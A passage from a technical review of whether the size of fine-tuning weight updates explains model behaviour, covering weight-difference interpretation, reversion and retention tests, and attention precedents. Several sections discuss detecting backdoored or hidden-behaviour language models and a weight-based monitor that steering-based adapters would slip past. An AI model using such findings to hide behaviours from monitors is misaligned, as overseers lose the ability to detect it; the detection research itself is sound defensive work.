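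Shin and colleagues' best version subtracts a learned matrix initialized to the average of the fine-tuned classifiers' weights. It reached 97.3% for ResNet and 79.1% for DINO, with two other architectures in between. An older method that uses only simple statistics of each layer's weights scored between 51% and 66%, so most of the information was in the detailed pattern of the weights. Shin and colleagues describe the attributes they recover as coarse, and they tested no language models.

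### Descriptions in words

A list of training classes is useful only to someone who already knows what to ask about. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train a model to describe its own update. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, and it has three steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each on something the researchers have chosen and therefore know.
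2. Train a single extra adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes the copy answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Add the extra adapter to copies left out of step 2 and compare the answers with the truth.

In the main test, each of 4,760 copies had a hidden topic that it brought up only if the user's message began with a trigger, a line containing a code that began with the right three digits. One copy, for example, responded to the trigger by comparing language models to basketball players. Goel and colleagues held back 100 copies and had another language model grade their answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 for copies of Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for copies of Gemma3-4B, even though nobody supplied the trigger. Without the extra adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12, respectively.

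The method also worked on copies trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. The extra adapter had to produce the headline, and its scores averaged 4.22 and 4.56. But an extra adapter trained for topics scored at most 1.25 on headlines, and one trained for headlines scored at most 1.22 on topics, so neither had learned to interpret updates in general. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether the extra adapter responds to the weights or to the activations they produce, since the model has to run to answer.

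The extra adapters they trained to report the hidden topic did so almost perfectly. When they trained adapters to report the trigger's three digits instead, none of 100 answers was right on any of the five models they tried, which is about what guessing would give. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour, much as a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy doesn't reveal the password. For the film comment, the hidden topic corresponds to a training reason (the training set was full of hostile comments about gay people) and the trigger to an input reason (the word "gay" set the classifier off).

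*LoRAcles* (2026) reports some progress on triggers. It trains language models to take an adapter's weights directly as input and answer questions about them. An automated process produces the training data by fine-tuning adapters on small sets of ordinary documents and then writing questions about those documents. The paper applies this method to Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B with up to 100,000 adapters, and performance kept improving as the number of adapters grew. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, and the first non-trivial success at putting semantic triggers into words. A semantic trigger is a meaningful condition, such as a subject of conversation, which may well be easier to recover than three arbitrary digits.

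The researchers also warn that these models are prone to hallucinations and report only the most salient changes. An ordinary toxicity classifier has learned about many subjects, so the models could easily omit the one that matters to the film reviewer. A description such as "reacts to mentions of gay people" would be a hypothesis about the comment, and someone would still have to test it by changing the comment.

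*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) comes closest to a signal about individual inputs. It takes the top singular vectors of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, and reports that they correspond to newly acquired behaviours. It then runs the model and measures how closely its activations line up with each vector. On models with a backdoor that disables their safety training, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. On models trained to forget a subject, it detected questions about that subject with up to 95.42% accuracy.

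Unlike a norm, this signal can differ between the film comment and its neighbours. A high value would show that the comment activates a direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights a lot. It would not show that the direction raised the toxic margin, because a detector can work from a reliable correlation alone.

### What Paul's 38 adapters show

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) compared the size of updates with other features and measured how the models behaved. The study covers 38 rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model.

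Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given responses. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer the more harmful response and six the less helpful one. Paul made another ten without training, by writing steering vectors into their matrices, and kept four from an earlier study.

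The features fall into three groups: magnitude (norms and singular values), shape (how evenly strength is spread across the singular values), and direction (how closely the top output directions match the average healthy adapter's). A simple classifier, logistic regression, was then tested on telling the kinds of adapter apart. The pilot used only magnitude and shape.

| Comparison | Features | Adapters tested | AUC |
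|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unhelpful DPO (pilot) | Magnitude | 6 | 0.275 |
| Harmful or unhelpful DPO (pilot) | Shape | 6 | 1.00 |
| Healthy or altered | All | 11 | 1.00 |
| Harmful or unhelpful DPO | All | 5 | 1.00 |
| Harmful or unhelpful DPO | All, value matrices only | 5 | 0.83 |
| Harmful or unhelpful DPO | All, query matrices only | 5 | 0.50 |

In the pilot, the two kinds of DPO adapter had the same norms at equal numbers of training steps, and the norms rose steadily with more steps. The size of the update therefore reflected how long training lasted, not its aim. The AUC of 0.275 comes from the way the classifier was tested and isn't a reversed signal. Paul held out one adapter at a time and trained the classifier on the other five, which made the held-out kind slightly rarer in the training set. A classifier with no other useful information then tends to predict the more common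 kind, which is the wrong answer, and the AUC falls below 0.5.

The classifier's perfect score at distinguishing healthy from altered adapters may only reflect differences in training method, because every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning and every altered one came from some other method. An adapter trained by DPO on the original, unreversed preferences would help settle this, but Paul's set doesn't include one.

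The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids that problem because they share a method and all its settings, but it had only five test adapters. Three of one kind and two of the other form six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly would give an AUC of 0.83. Paul concludes that the query matrices record that something changed, while the value matrices record what changed. On these numbers, that conclusion rests on two or three pairs, and Paul's 95% interval for the value matrices runs from 0.25 to 1.00.

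The test adapters may also not have been independent of the training adapters. The DPO adapters shared a random seed and used 200 training examples, and within each kind they differed mainly in the number of steps. A test adapter trained for 300 steps was probably very similar to one trained for 600 steps on the same examples, so the classifier may have recognised those 200 examples instead of the objective.

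Paul then applied a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steering adapters, and the AUC was 0.00. Paul reads this as a perfect signal with the labels reversed, and warns that a monitor trained on DPO adapters would pass steering-based attacks as safe. Paul describes every steering adapter as getting a lower "altered" score than every DPO adapter, but a monitor depends on how steering adapters score against healthy ones. The steering adapters also made the model produce incoherent text at every strength. Paul acknowledges that the 0.00 may reflect this failure and not a general difference between methods, but either way, the perfect score within one method didn't carry over to the next.

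### Prediction of harmful behaviour

Paul also gave the models 330 harmful instructions and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to judge whether they complied. The adapters trained to prefer harmful responses complied with 26.6% of the instructions on average, the unhelpful ones with 15.3% and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Paul left out the steered models because Llama Guard marked almost all of their incoherent output as unsafe, whereas GPT-4o found none of 300 such responses harmful. Across the remaining 24 models, the rank correlation between the weight-based score and the compliance rate was 0.72.

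That figure mostly reflects a difference between two groups. The healthy adapters all scored close to 0.001 and the DPO adapters close to 0.999, so the score barely ranks adapters within either group. The groups also differ in training method, which raises the same doubt about the correlation as about the perfect AUC.

Within the adapters trained on harmful preferences, the Frobenius norm ranked the models well by compliance, with a correlation of about 0.99. Longer training raised both the norm and the compliance rate, so the correlation alone doesn't show that size matters. The norm is also of little use without knowledge of the training method. In an earlier set of Paul's adapters, the average norm and shape after 600 steps of DPO were within 4% of the healthy average, but the adapters' behaviour differed from the healthy models' more than at any earlier stage.

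Paul could also identify the training objective from activations, with 100% accuracy at every layer. The activation directions that separated the objectives had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.1 with the top output directions of the weight updates. Paul takes this as a sign that weights and activations provide independent evidence. But a query matrix's output directions are in query space, while the activation directions are in hidden-state space, so their coordinates mean different things. A cosine near zero would be unsurprising even if the update caused the whole difference in activations.

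### Why a difference between models need not explain a decision

In all the prediction studies, each data point is a whole model. Han and colleagues label each adapter as a whole, and Paul's compliance rate is an average over 330 instructions. The film reviewer's question is about one model and one comment, so predictions about whole models can't answer it, however accurate they are.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 toxicity classifiers. Half were trained on data full of hostile comments about gay people, and they wrongly remove 30% of friendly comments containing the word "gay". The other half wrongly remove 10%. A predictor using the third singular direction of layer 9's update separates the two halves with an AUC of 1.00. The site's classifier belongs to the first half, and it removed the film comment, but this does not show that direction 3 caused the removal.

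This could be wrong in at least three ways. First, direction 3 may be a by-product of the hostile training data that has no effect on any verdict, in which case removing it would leave the 30% unchanged. Second, it may cause many wrongful removals but not this one. Perhaps the classifier removed the film comment because of the word "idiotic", and the classifiers in the other half would have removed it too. Third, direction 3 may push the film comment's margin down while pushing most others up, since the average effect across comments doesn't determine the sign of the effect on each one.

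A predictor can also miss a component that is essential to a decision, if that component doesn't differ between models. If all 200 classifiers learned the same response to insults, that response can't help tell them apart, and a good predictor will ignore it. The best version of displacement probing subtracts what the fine-tuned models have in common, which improves its accuracy. If the common part is what reacts to "idiotic", the method discards the reason the film comment was removed.

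In symbols, let m(ΔW, x) be the toxic margin of the classifier with update ΔW on comment x. The prediction studies relate features of ΔW to a label for the whole model, or to something like the average of m(ΔW, x) over many comments. The component reason for one verdict depends on

m(ΔW, x) − m(ΔW′, x),

where x is the film comment and ΔW′ is the same update with direction 3 removed. To find this difference, an engineer needs one classifier and two runs. The other 199 classifiers are useful for suggesting which direction to remove.

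### Mediation across checkpoints and within one run

Mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, might help close the gap. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) apply it to fine-tuned chat models in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets: general instructions, engineering, law, cybersecurity and two collections of harmful material. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) every 50 steps and measured how often attacks got it to produce harmful output.

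In their causal diagram, the cause is a feature of the dataset, such as how toxic its prompts are, and the outcome is the attack success rate. The intermediate variable, or mediator, is drift, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states at consecutive checkpoints. For prompt toxicity, they estimate a total effect of 0.88, of which 0.82 passes through drift (the indirect effect) and 0.06 does not (the direct effect).

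Pandey and colleagues also tracked the norms of the adapter factors A and B. After 500 steps, the combined norm reached 19.8 for one of the harmful datasets, compared with 18.8 for general instructions. It was already about 18.5 or higher in all six runs after 50 steps, so most of the total probably comes from A's random starting values. An appendix lists these norms among the values used in the mediation analysis, but every effect they report passes through hidden-state drift, and they give no separate estimate for the norms. The study therefore doesn't establish that the data has its effect through adapter size.

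The drift estimates also need caution. Six datasets give only six values for each feature, and the two harmful ones differ from the others in more than toxicity, including much longer responses. Successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent observations. No one set drift directly to test its effect, so the causal interpretation depends on the diagram being correct. Drift between neighbouring checkpoints also measures how fast a model is changing, not how much it has changed in total. By step 500 it had fallen to about 0.0001 for both harmful datasets, well below the 0.0026 for general instructions, but attacks on the models trained on harmful data still succeeded about as often as at step 50. For toxicity in the responses, Pandey and colleagues report a direct effect of 0.84 with a p-value of 0.59, so the data are compatible with no direct effect.

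Even a flawless version of this analysis would concern mediation across training runs, meaning whether a dataset affects the rate of harmful output by changing the model. Each observation is a checkpoint. The analysis could support an explanation of training's effects, such as that training on toxic prompts makes models easier to attack because it shifts their hidden states.

Within a forward pass, a single run of a fixed model, mediation follows a different chain, from a word in the film comment through an activation to the margin. A mediator has to change when its cause changes. Adapter norms are the same for every comment, so they can't be mediators here, but the contribution ΔWx at layer 9 could be.

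## Whether the largest updates are the ones that matter

Researchers sometimes explain a classifier by pointing to its largest weight changes. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B with LoRA to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They trained each classifier twice, once on the ratings alone and once on the ratings with written explanations. The version trained with explanations had the lower loss when predicting ratings for new conversations in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

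To find out what the explanations had changed, Shah and colleagues took the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two adapters for each type of matrix. The query matrices, which help determine how much each token attends to the others, differed most in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the other six, either the gate or the up projection matrices in the MLP layers differed most. They conclude that explanations mainly affect the model's ability to attend to relevant tokens and to regulate the flow of information through its MLP layers.

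This conclusion depends on premise 2, that large updates matter most to the output. The norms only measure the distance between two sets of weights, and nobody removed the query updates to see whether the better ratings disappeared. A large update to the query weights may not even change attention. Attention scores are dot products of query and key vectors, so a change to a query that is perpendicular to the keys leaves the scores unchanged.

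The ranking also depends on whether the norm is adjusted for matrix size. In Mistral-7B, a key or value matrix has a quarter as many entries as a query matrix. For naturalness on the first dataset, the key difference was 77% as large as the query difference. If these are norms of the full updates, the typical key entry differed about 1.5 times as much as the typical query entry, and the same adjustment puts both key and value matrices ahead of query matrices in all 18 combinations. Key matrices also affect attention scores, so part of the conclusion might still hold. But larger differences in value matrices would suggest that explanations change what one token passes to another.

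As a more direct control, Shah and colleagues replaced the explanations with random words and retrained the naturalness classifier. Words drawn at random from the dictionary gave mixed results, but words drawn at random from the real explanations consistently beat training on ratings alone. Coherent explanations did better still. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't require reasoning in the training text. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

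The control models, trained on jumbled words, could also have tested whether the differences in the query matrices show that the model learned to find relevant tokens. If the query matrices differed just as much in the control models, the differences would be weak evidence of that learning. But the paper reports no weight differences for the control models. It does report that the pattern across matrix types was already visible after 200 training examples, which makes it plausible that the pattern partly reflects how the optimiser moves each type of matrix, regardless of the text.

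### Keeping and removing the largest parts of an adapter

*Frames2LoRA* includes the missing kind of test, but on a rather different system. Its adapters are generated from videos rather than fine-tuned, and the task is to caption a video from the adapter alone. The question is still whether the largest updates are the ones that matter.

Each adapter has rank 16, so it is the sum of 16 rank-one slices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. The researchers ranked the slices by Frobenius norm, which for a single slice equals the norm of the column times the norm of the row. For a whole adapter, the product of the norms of B and A is only an upper bound on its Frobenius norm. The researchers then kept or removed slices and scored captions for 500 videos by Token-F1, which measures word overlap between a caption and a reference. The score was 0.0561 without an adapter and 0.1262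 with all 16 slices.

| Number of slices (k) | Keep the k largest | Keep k at random | Keep the k smallest | Remove the k largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0894 | 0.0709 | 0.0556 | 0.1317 |
| 2 | 0.1097 | 0.0712 | 0.0662 | 0.1277 |
| 4 | 0.1196 | 0.0991 | 0.0803 | 0.1275 |
| 8 | 0.1264 | 0.1215 | 0.1128 | 0.1128 |

Size is a good guide here to which slices of the adapter to keep. The largest slice alone provides just under half of the adapter's gain, the four largest together provide about 90%, and the smallest provides none. When eight slices are kept, choosing them by size has only a small advantage over choosing at random, and the confidence intervals overlap.

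A slice's size is a poor guide to whether the adapter needs it. Removing the largest slice raised the score slightly, from 0.1262 to 0.1317. The intervals overlap (0.117 to 0.136 and 0.123 to 0.141), so this may not be a real improvement, but there is no sign of harm. Removing the four largest did no measurable harm either. The remaining slices can evidently do most of what the large ones do, so a slice can provide close to half of what is needed on its own and still be unnecessary. The researchers also suggest that the largest slice may carry a general captioning pattern, and that removing it leaves more room for details of the particular video. They didn't test this idea, but it fits the fact that the same slice is the largest for all 500 videos.

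Oddly, the full adapter's score of 0.126 is about half the 0.256 that the same-sized model gets on the same benchmark in the paper's main results. The set-ups presumably differ, and the slices might rank differently in the better-performing one.

The second experiment removed the adapter from one layer at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of a reference answer. Removing relatively large updates from some early layers barely changed the log-probability, while removing the updates from several later layers lowered it more. The paper calls this a "norm–function dissociation". The engineer found that the toxicity classifier's largest update is in layer 9, but that update may likewise have little effect on the classifier's output.

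Update size identifies which slices matter but not which layers do, probably because all 16 slices act within the same matrices. They receive the same inputs, and the same later layers process what they add. Two layers differ in both respects, so updates with equal norms can have very different effects.

### Weights that changed and activations that shifted

If the largest updates mattered most, we would expect them where the model's internal activations changed most. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* for two models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, one specialised in mathematics and one for general use. They compared the models channel by channel, where a channel is one coordinate of a layer's output and corresponds to one row of a weight matrix.

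One ranking orders the channels by how much their weights differ between the models, and another by how much their outputs differ on a given kind of text. The top 1% of each ranking contains 17,505 channels. For English mathematics, 816 channels were in both lists, an overlap of 4.7%. Across mathematics and science in English and Arabic, the overlap ranged from 3.8% to 5.6%, compared with 1% for random lists. Channels in the top 1% by weight change are thus four to six times as likely as random channels to be in the top 1% by output change, but about 95% of them are not.

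A simple explanation for the low overlap is that changes in earlier layers alter a channel's input, so its output can shift a lot even if its own weights barely changed. Jin and colleagues instead interpret the mismatch as a sign that fine-tuning may leave some important parameters poorly trained. The overlap figures give no reason to prefer their interpretation to the simpler one.

Activation shift, like the size of a weight change, is only a correlate of importance, so the mismatch alone can't establish which list is better. Jin and colleagues also ran an intervention. They moved the 4.73% of parameters with the largest activation shifts in the mathematics model toward the general model's values, hoping to restore its ability to answer science questions in nine languages. Accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, compared with 13.0% under TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest weight changes.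 But the questions come from GPQA, a test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%, and even the general model scored only 25.5%. The gain may therefore come largely from more answers being in the expected format, which makes it weak evidence about where scientific ability lies.

### Large weights in image classifiers

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, studied the same assumption for the weights themselves rather than their updates. Engineers who prune networks to shrink them often delete the weights closest to zero, assuming these matter least. The researchers tested individual weights (the "neurons" of the title) in three image classifiers: the small LeNet-5 and the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

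In the first test, Chen and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero, ranked the weights by the effect on accuracy, and compared that ranking with one by size. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with 10% expected by chance. This probably understates the connection, because zeroing one weight among millions barely changes accuracy. In the larger networks, the ranking by effect is therefore mostly noise, and no other ranking could match it closely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the result most reliable for LeNet.

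Changing many weights at once gives a much stronger signal. When Chen and colleagues added the same small constant to every weight in the largest tenth of ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 45 percentage points. It fell by 15 points when they changed the next-largest tenth, about 1 point for the smallest tenth, and 6 points for a random tenth. Multiplying and dividing the weights had even larger effects, but multiplication changes large weights by larger amounts, which accounts for some of the difference. On a second image dataset, the losses stopped following the order of weight size below the largest fifth or so, and ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from changes to its smallest tenth than from changes to most of the middle tenths.

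So the largest weights matter a great deal as a group, even though a given large weight often doesn't. In the third test, which removed a band of weights and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data, the ResNets recovered almost fully unless the band lay around the largest 0.1%. The study does not report how much results varied between repeated runs, and it concerns weights that training built up from the start. Its results don't directly apply to ΔW, since a huge pretrained weight can have an update of zero. But if updates behave similarly, the very largest deserve much more attention than the other large ones.

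### Attention weights as a precedent

Researchers have already had a similar argument about attention weights. The network computes these weights afresh for each text instead of storing them in the model. They are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the vectors for the text's words or sentences. They are easy to display as a heat map over the words, and many papers presented such maps as explanations. If "idiotic" had an attention weight of 0.6 in the film comment and "gay" had 0.05, readers would naturally conclude that the insult got the comment removed.

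Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this on text classifiers that assigned questions to ten topics or predicted a review's rating. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They first compared removing the largest weight with removing one picked at random. Removing the largest usually changed the output probabilities more, which is some evidence that attention weights indicate importance. But in their main architecture, 84% to 90% of the predictions stayed the same after either removal, and only 8% to 12% changed when the largest weight was removed but not when the random one was. A text about football may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so removing one doesn't change the prediction.

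Removing single attention weights can't distinguish a redundant component from a useless one, so Serrano and Smith also removed weights one after another, in order of size, until the prediction changed. They compared this with three other orders: random, by gradient (how quickly the winning class's probability changes as the weight changes), and by gradient times weight. A good ranking should change the prediction after few removals. Ordering by size took fewer removals than random order, but often more than ordering by gradient. In every model that processed words in context before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer removals than the size order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it took more. Ordering by gradient times weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

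Jain and Wallace, working independently in the same year, asked whether attention identifies the words that matter to the whole model, and found that it does so very inconsistently. Serrano and Smith deliberately chose an easier test by asking only about the vectors that enter the attention layer, and attention still did poorly. But when they removed the part of the network that mixes information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which suggests a partial defence of attention. Once a recurrent network has processed a sentence, the vector for "film" may already contain much of what "idiotic" contributed, so a low weight on "idiotic" doesn't mean that the model ignored the insult. This may explain some of what Jain and Wallace found, since their classifiers also used recurrent networks.

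Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test, which is based on changed predictions, would miss an attention weight that identified something that raised the score of a losing class. They also tested only the final attention layer of fairly simple networks, so the figures don't carry over to transformers, which have many attention layers. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator.

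For update norms the precedent is discouraging. Attention weights often failed even though they vary with the text, which an update's norm doesn't.

### Routing shares

Block Attention Residuals, a recent architecture, provides an even clearer case because it shows which earlier parts of the network each layer draws on. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Block Attention Residuals instead gives each attention or MLP step a weighted average of earlier states as its input. The weights add up to 1, so each weight is one earlier state's share of the average, and anyone can read these shares as the model runs.

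Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared these shares with the effect of removing each source. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had to look up a value in a short list of key-value pairs, choosing from four answers. Javadov set each source's share to zero in turn, rescaled the others, and measured the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer over 200 questions.

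| Source | Share in attention steps | Drop when removed | Share in MLP steps | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP steps, the current block has by far the largest share, but removing the embeddings lowers the log-probability of the correct answer five times as much. Removing the embeddings lowers it by 6.38, which makes the correct answer roughly 590 times less likely, while removing the current block lowers it by 1.25, which makes the answer 3.5 times less likely. The embeddings have a similar share in the attention steps, but removing them there has little effect. The previous block has a 9% to 10% share in both the MLP and attention steps, and removing it has no detectable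 effect in either.

A share multiplies a vector, but it doesn't show how long the vector is or whether the next step needs its contents. An update's norm has the same two limitations. Javadov also notes that removing a source tests only whether the model relies on that path, because other sources may supply the same information once their shares grow. So the previous block could be redundant rather than useless.

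As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model of the same size into the new architecture, with shares fixed by a formula. These shares, with 84% on the current block, looked like data about the model, but they were the same for every input and reflected only the formula. LoRA norms can mislead in a similar but milder way when they depend on the developer's choice of scale. The study covers one trained model on an artificial task, with accuracy only a little above 50%, so the pattern may be unusual, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a share can't be assumed to measure an effect.

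### When size is a usable guide

A short calculation explains most of these results. Let G be the gradient of the toxic margin with respect to one weight matrix, computed for the film comment. Each entry of G is the rate at which the margin changes when that weight changes. If the update isn't too large, switching it off lowers the margin by about

Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ = ‖G‖_F ‖ΔW‖_F cos θ,

where θ is the angle between G and ΔW when each is treated as one long vector. The norm of the update is only one of three factors. Suppose layer 9's update has norm 8, its gradient has norm 0.1, and the cosine is 0.05. Its effect is 0.04. An update at layer 20 with norm 1, a gradient of norm 0.5 and a cosine of 0.4 has an effect of 0.2, five times as much.

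Size therefore ranks updates correctly only when the other two factors vary much less than the norms do. Slices of the same matrix share a gradient, which removes one source of error and may be why size did reasonably well in *Frames2LoRA*. Different layers share neither factor. The cosine is the bigger concern because it can be negative and can vary enormously between updates, since two random directions in a matrix with a million entries typically have a cosine of only about 0.001. An engineer who can compute the gradient should use the whole product. Serrano and Smith similarly got better rankings by multiplying attention weights by gradients. The product is an approximation and can miss redundant updates, whose removal other updates compensate for.

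An update is sometimes small enough to rule out as the sole cause of a classification, though a large size doesn't prove that an update was the cause. If an update adds its output directly to the final vector and the head reads that vector without normalising it, the update can change the margin by at most ‖c‖σ₁‖x‖, where c is the class direction, σ₁ is the update's largest singular value and x is its input. With ‖c‖ = 2, σ₁ = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 20, the limit is 0.4. The film comment's margin is 1.3, so this update cannot have decided the verdict by itself. For earlier layers, the limit must allow for amplification by later layers, which usually makes it too loose to exclude anything. An update that is merely smaller than the others may still be harmful, and a shortcut can lie in directions with small singular values.

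An engineer studying a single comment may have little need to rank the updates. An adapter on all seven matrices in each of 32 layers contains 224 updates, and switching off each one in turn takes 224 extra runs, which is minutes at most. Ranking saves substantial work when the candidates are combinations, because there are 24,976 pairs alone. Redundancy makes combinations hard to avoid, and it is also a reason to test a group of updates both by reverting it and by keeping only that group. Size is then a quick way to choose the first groups to try, provided that the engineer also tries random groups with the same number of updates. If reverting the ten largest updates changes no more verdicts than reverting ten random ones, size did not help identify the important updates.

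## Removing an update and keeping only that update

An engineer can test layer 9's update by removing it and seeing what the classifier loses, or by removing all the other updates and seeing what the classifier still gains. The two tests often disagree because fine-tuning can leave a classifier with several updates that support the same classification.

### Two tests and their scores

Reversion starts from the fine-tuned classifier, restores the chosen weights to their pretrained values, and leaves every other update in place. Retention keeps the chosen updates and restores all the other weights. Neither test involves any retraining. If A is accuracy on a test set, the two scores are

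necessity cost = A(fine-tuned) − A(update reverted)

recovery = [A(only this update kept) − A(pretrained)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(pretrained)]

Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. Reverting one update lowers accuracy to 88%, and keeping only that update gives 81%. The necessity loss is then 2 points, and the recovery is 21/30, or 70% of the gain. Dividing the loss by the gain as well makes the two comparable. The result is 2/30, or 7%, so the update can supply 70% of the improvement even though removing it loses only 7%.

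Both scores can also be computed from the margin, or from the loss if the signs are reversed. If the classifier has a new head, the engineer can keep the trained head in every run, so that "pretrained" means the old layers under it. A high recovery doesn't mean that the update works alone, since the model still uses the pretrained weights.

### A cause that removal misses

The made-up classifier with classes A and B had a margin for A of −0.5 before fine-tuning. Update 1 added nothing to the margin and update 2 added 0.8. Suppose a third update adds 0.7. With all three, the margin is −0.5 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.0, and the classifier predicts A.

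| Update tested | Margin with it reverted | Decision | Margin with only it kept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 1.0 | A | −0.5 | B |
| Update 2 | 0.2 | A | 0.3 | A |
| Update 3 | 0.3 | A | 0.2 | A |

The classifier would predict B without any of the updates, but reverting just one leaves the decision at A, so each update looks irrelevant when tested this way. Keeping only one update distinguishes them, because update 2 or update 3 alone is enough for A and update 1 isn't.

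Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies the point to neural networks, where some activations may have helped to cause a behaviour even if changing them leaves it the same.

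Keeping only one update can also miss causes. Suppose layer 9's update makes the toxicity classifier detect insults, and layer 12's update makes that detection raise the toxic score. Reverting either update removes the toxic verdict, but neither update produces it alone, so both appear to have no effect when each is kept without the other.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an AND gate. In an OR gate, either part is enough. The paper proves that tests which remove parts can't find every part of an OR gate, and that tests which restore parts can't find every part of an AND gate. Both kinds of test work on an ADDER gate, where the parts' effects add up.

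The made-up classifier is an OR gate if we look at its decision and an ADDER gate if we look at its margin. Reverting update 2 doesn't change the decision but lowers the margin by 0.8. Mueller thinks effects in neural networks usually add up in this way, and notes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. If he is right, an engineer who records margins will miss far fewer causes than one who records only labels.

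### Five fine-tuned image classifiers

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) compare the two tests most thoroughly in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*. They studied CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space and classifies an image by finding the class description with the most similar vector. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of the image network and froze the vectors for the class descriptions. The pretrained model could therefore attempt every task before fine-tuning, which gives a proper starting point for measuring recovery.

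Liao and colleagues used five settings. Four applied a large version of CLIP to computer-drawn financial charts (13 patterns), flowers, satellite images (EuroSAT) and aircraft. The fifth repeated the flower task with a smaller version. The researchers grouped the updates by type of matrix. The table covers the attention layers' value and output matrices (VO) and the MLP matrices.

| Setting | Accuracy before → after | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from VO alone | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from MLP alone |
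|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.000 | 0.808 | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 0.015 | 0.547 | 0.050 | 0.862 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0% → 97.7% | 0.010 | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 0.061 | 0.428 | 0.127 | 0.682 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 0.030 | 0.438 | 0.124 | 0.808 |

On charts, the VO updates alone gave 82.2% accuracy, which is 81% of the gain from fine-tuning, yet reverting them left accuracy at 98.5%. Someone who ran only the removal test could therefore wrongly conclude that the VO updates do nothing. The MLP updates were also nearly sufficient alone and nearly unnecessary when the other updates were kept.

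Keeping only the updates to the query and key matrices (QK) means reverting VO, MLP and the normalisation layers together. This recovered 0.337 of the gain on charts, for an accuracy of about 42%. Reverting VO alone did not lower accuracy and reverting MLP alone lowered it by 1.4 points, but reverting both along with the normalisation updates lowered it by about 56 points. The normalisation updates recovered none of the gain when kept alone.

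Liao and colleagues call two groups of updates operationally redundant when each recovers much of the gain on its own and reverting either one lowers accuracy by at most five points. Charts, EuroSAT and flowers on the larger model meet the five-point limit. The limit is generous for flowers, where fine-tuning gained only 20 points and reverting the MLP updates loses about a quarter of that gain. On aircraft, reverting the VO updates loses 14% of the gain and reverting the MLP updates loses 29%, so neither group is dispensable.

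They had originally predicted that the VO updates would be both unnecessary and insufficient, with a recovery of at most 0.25, but the results in all five settings contradicted this. They applied the five-point limit to every group of updates only when revising the paper, so redundancy is an interpretation of these results rather than a confirmed prediction.

### Spare margin

Accuracy doesn't capture all the damage from reverting an update. When Liao and colleagues reverted the VO updates on charts, the average margin of the correct class fell from 7.576 to 6.057. The margin also fell in the other four settings. The results for loss (cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the correct class) were closer to those for accuracy. Reverting VO had no detectable effect on the loss on charts or EuroSAT, while keeping only VO recovered 75% of the improvement on charts and 82% on EuroSAT.

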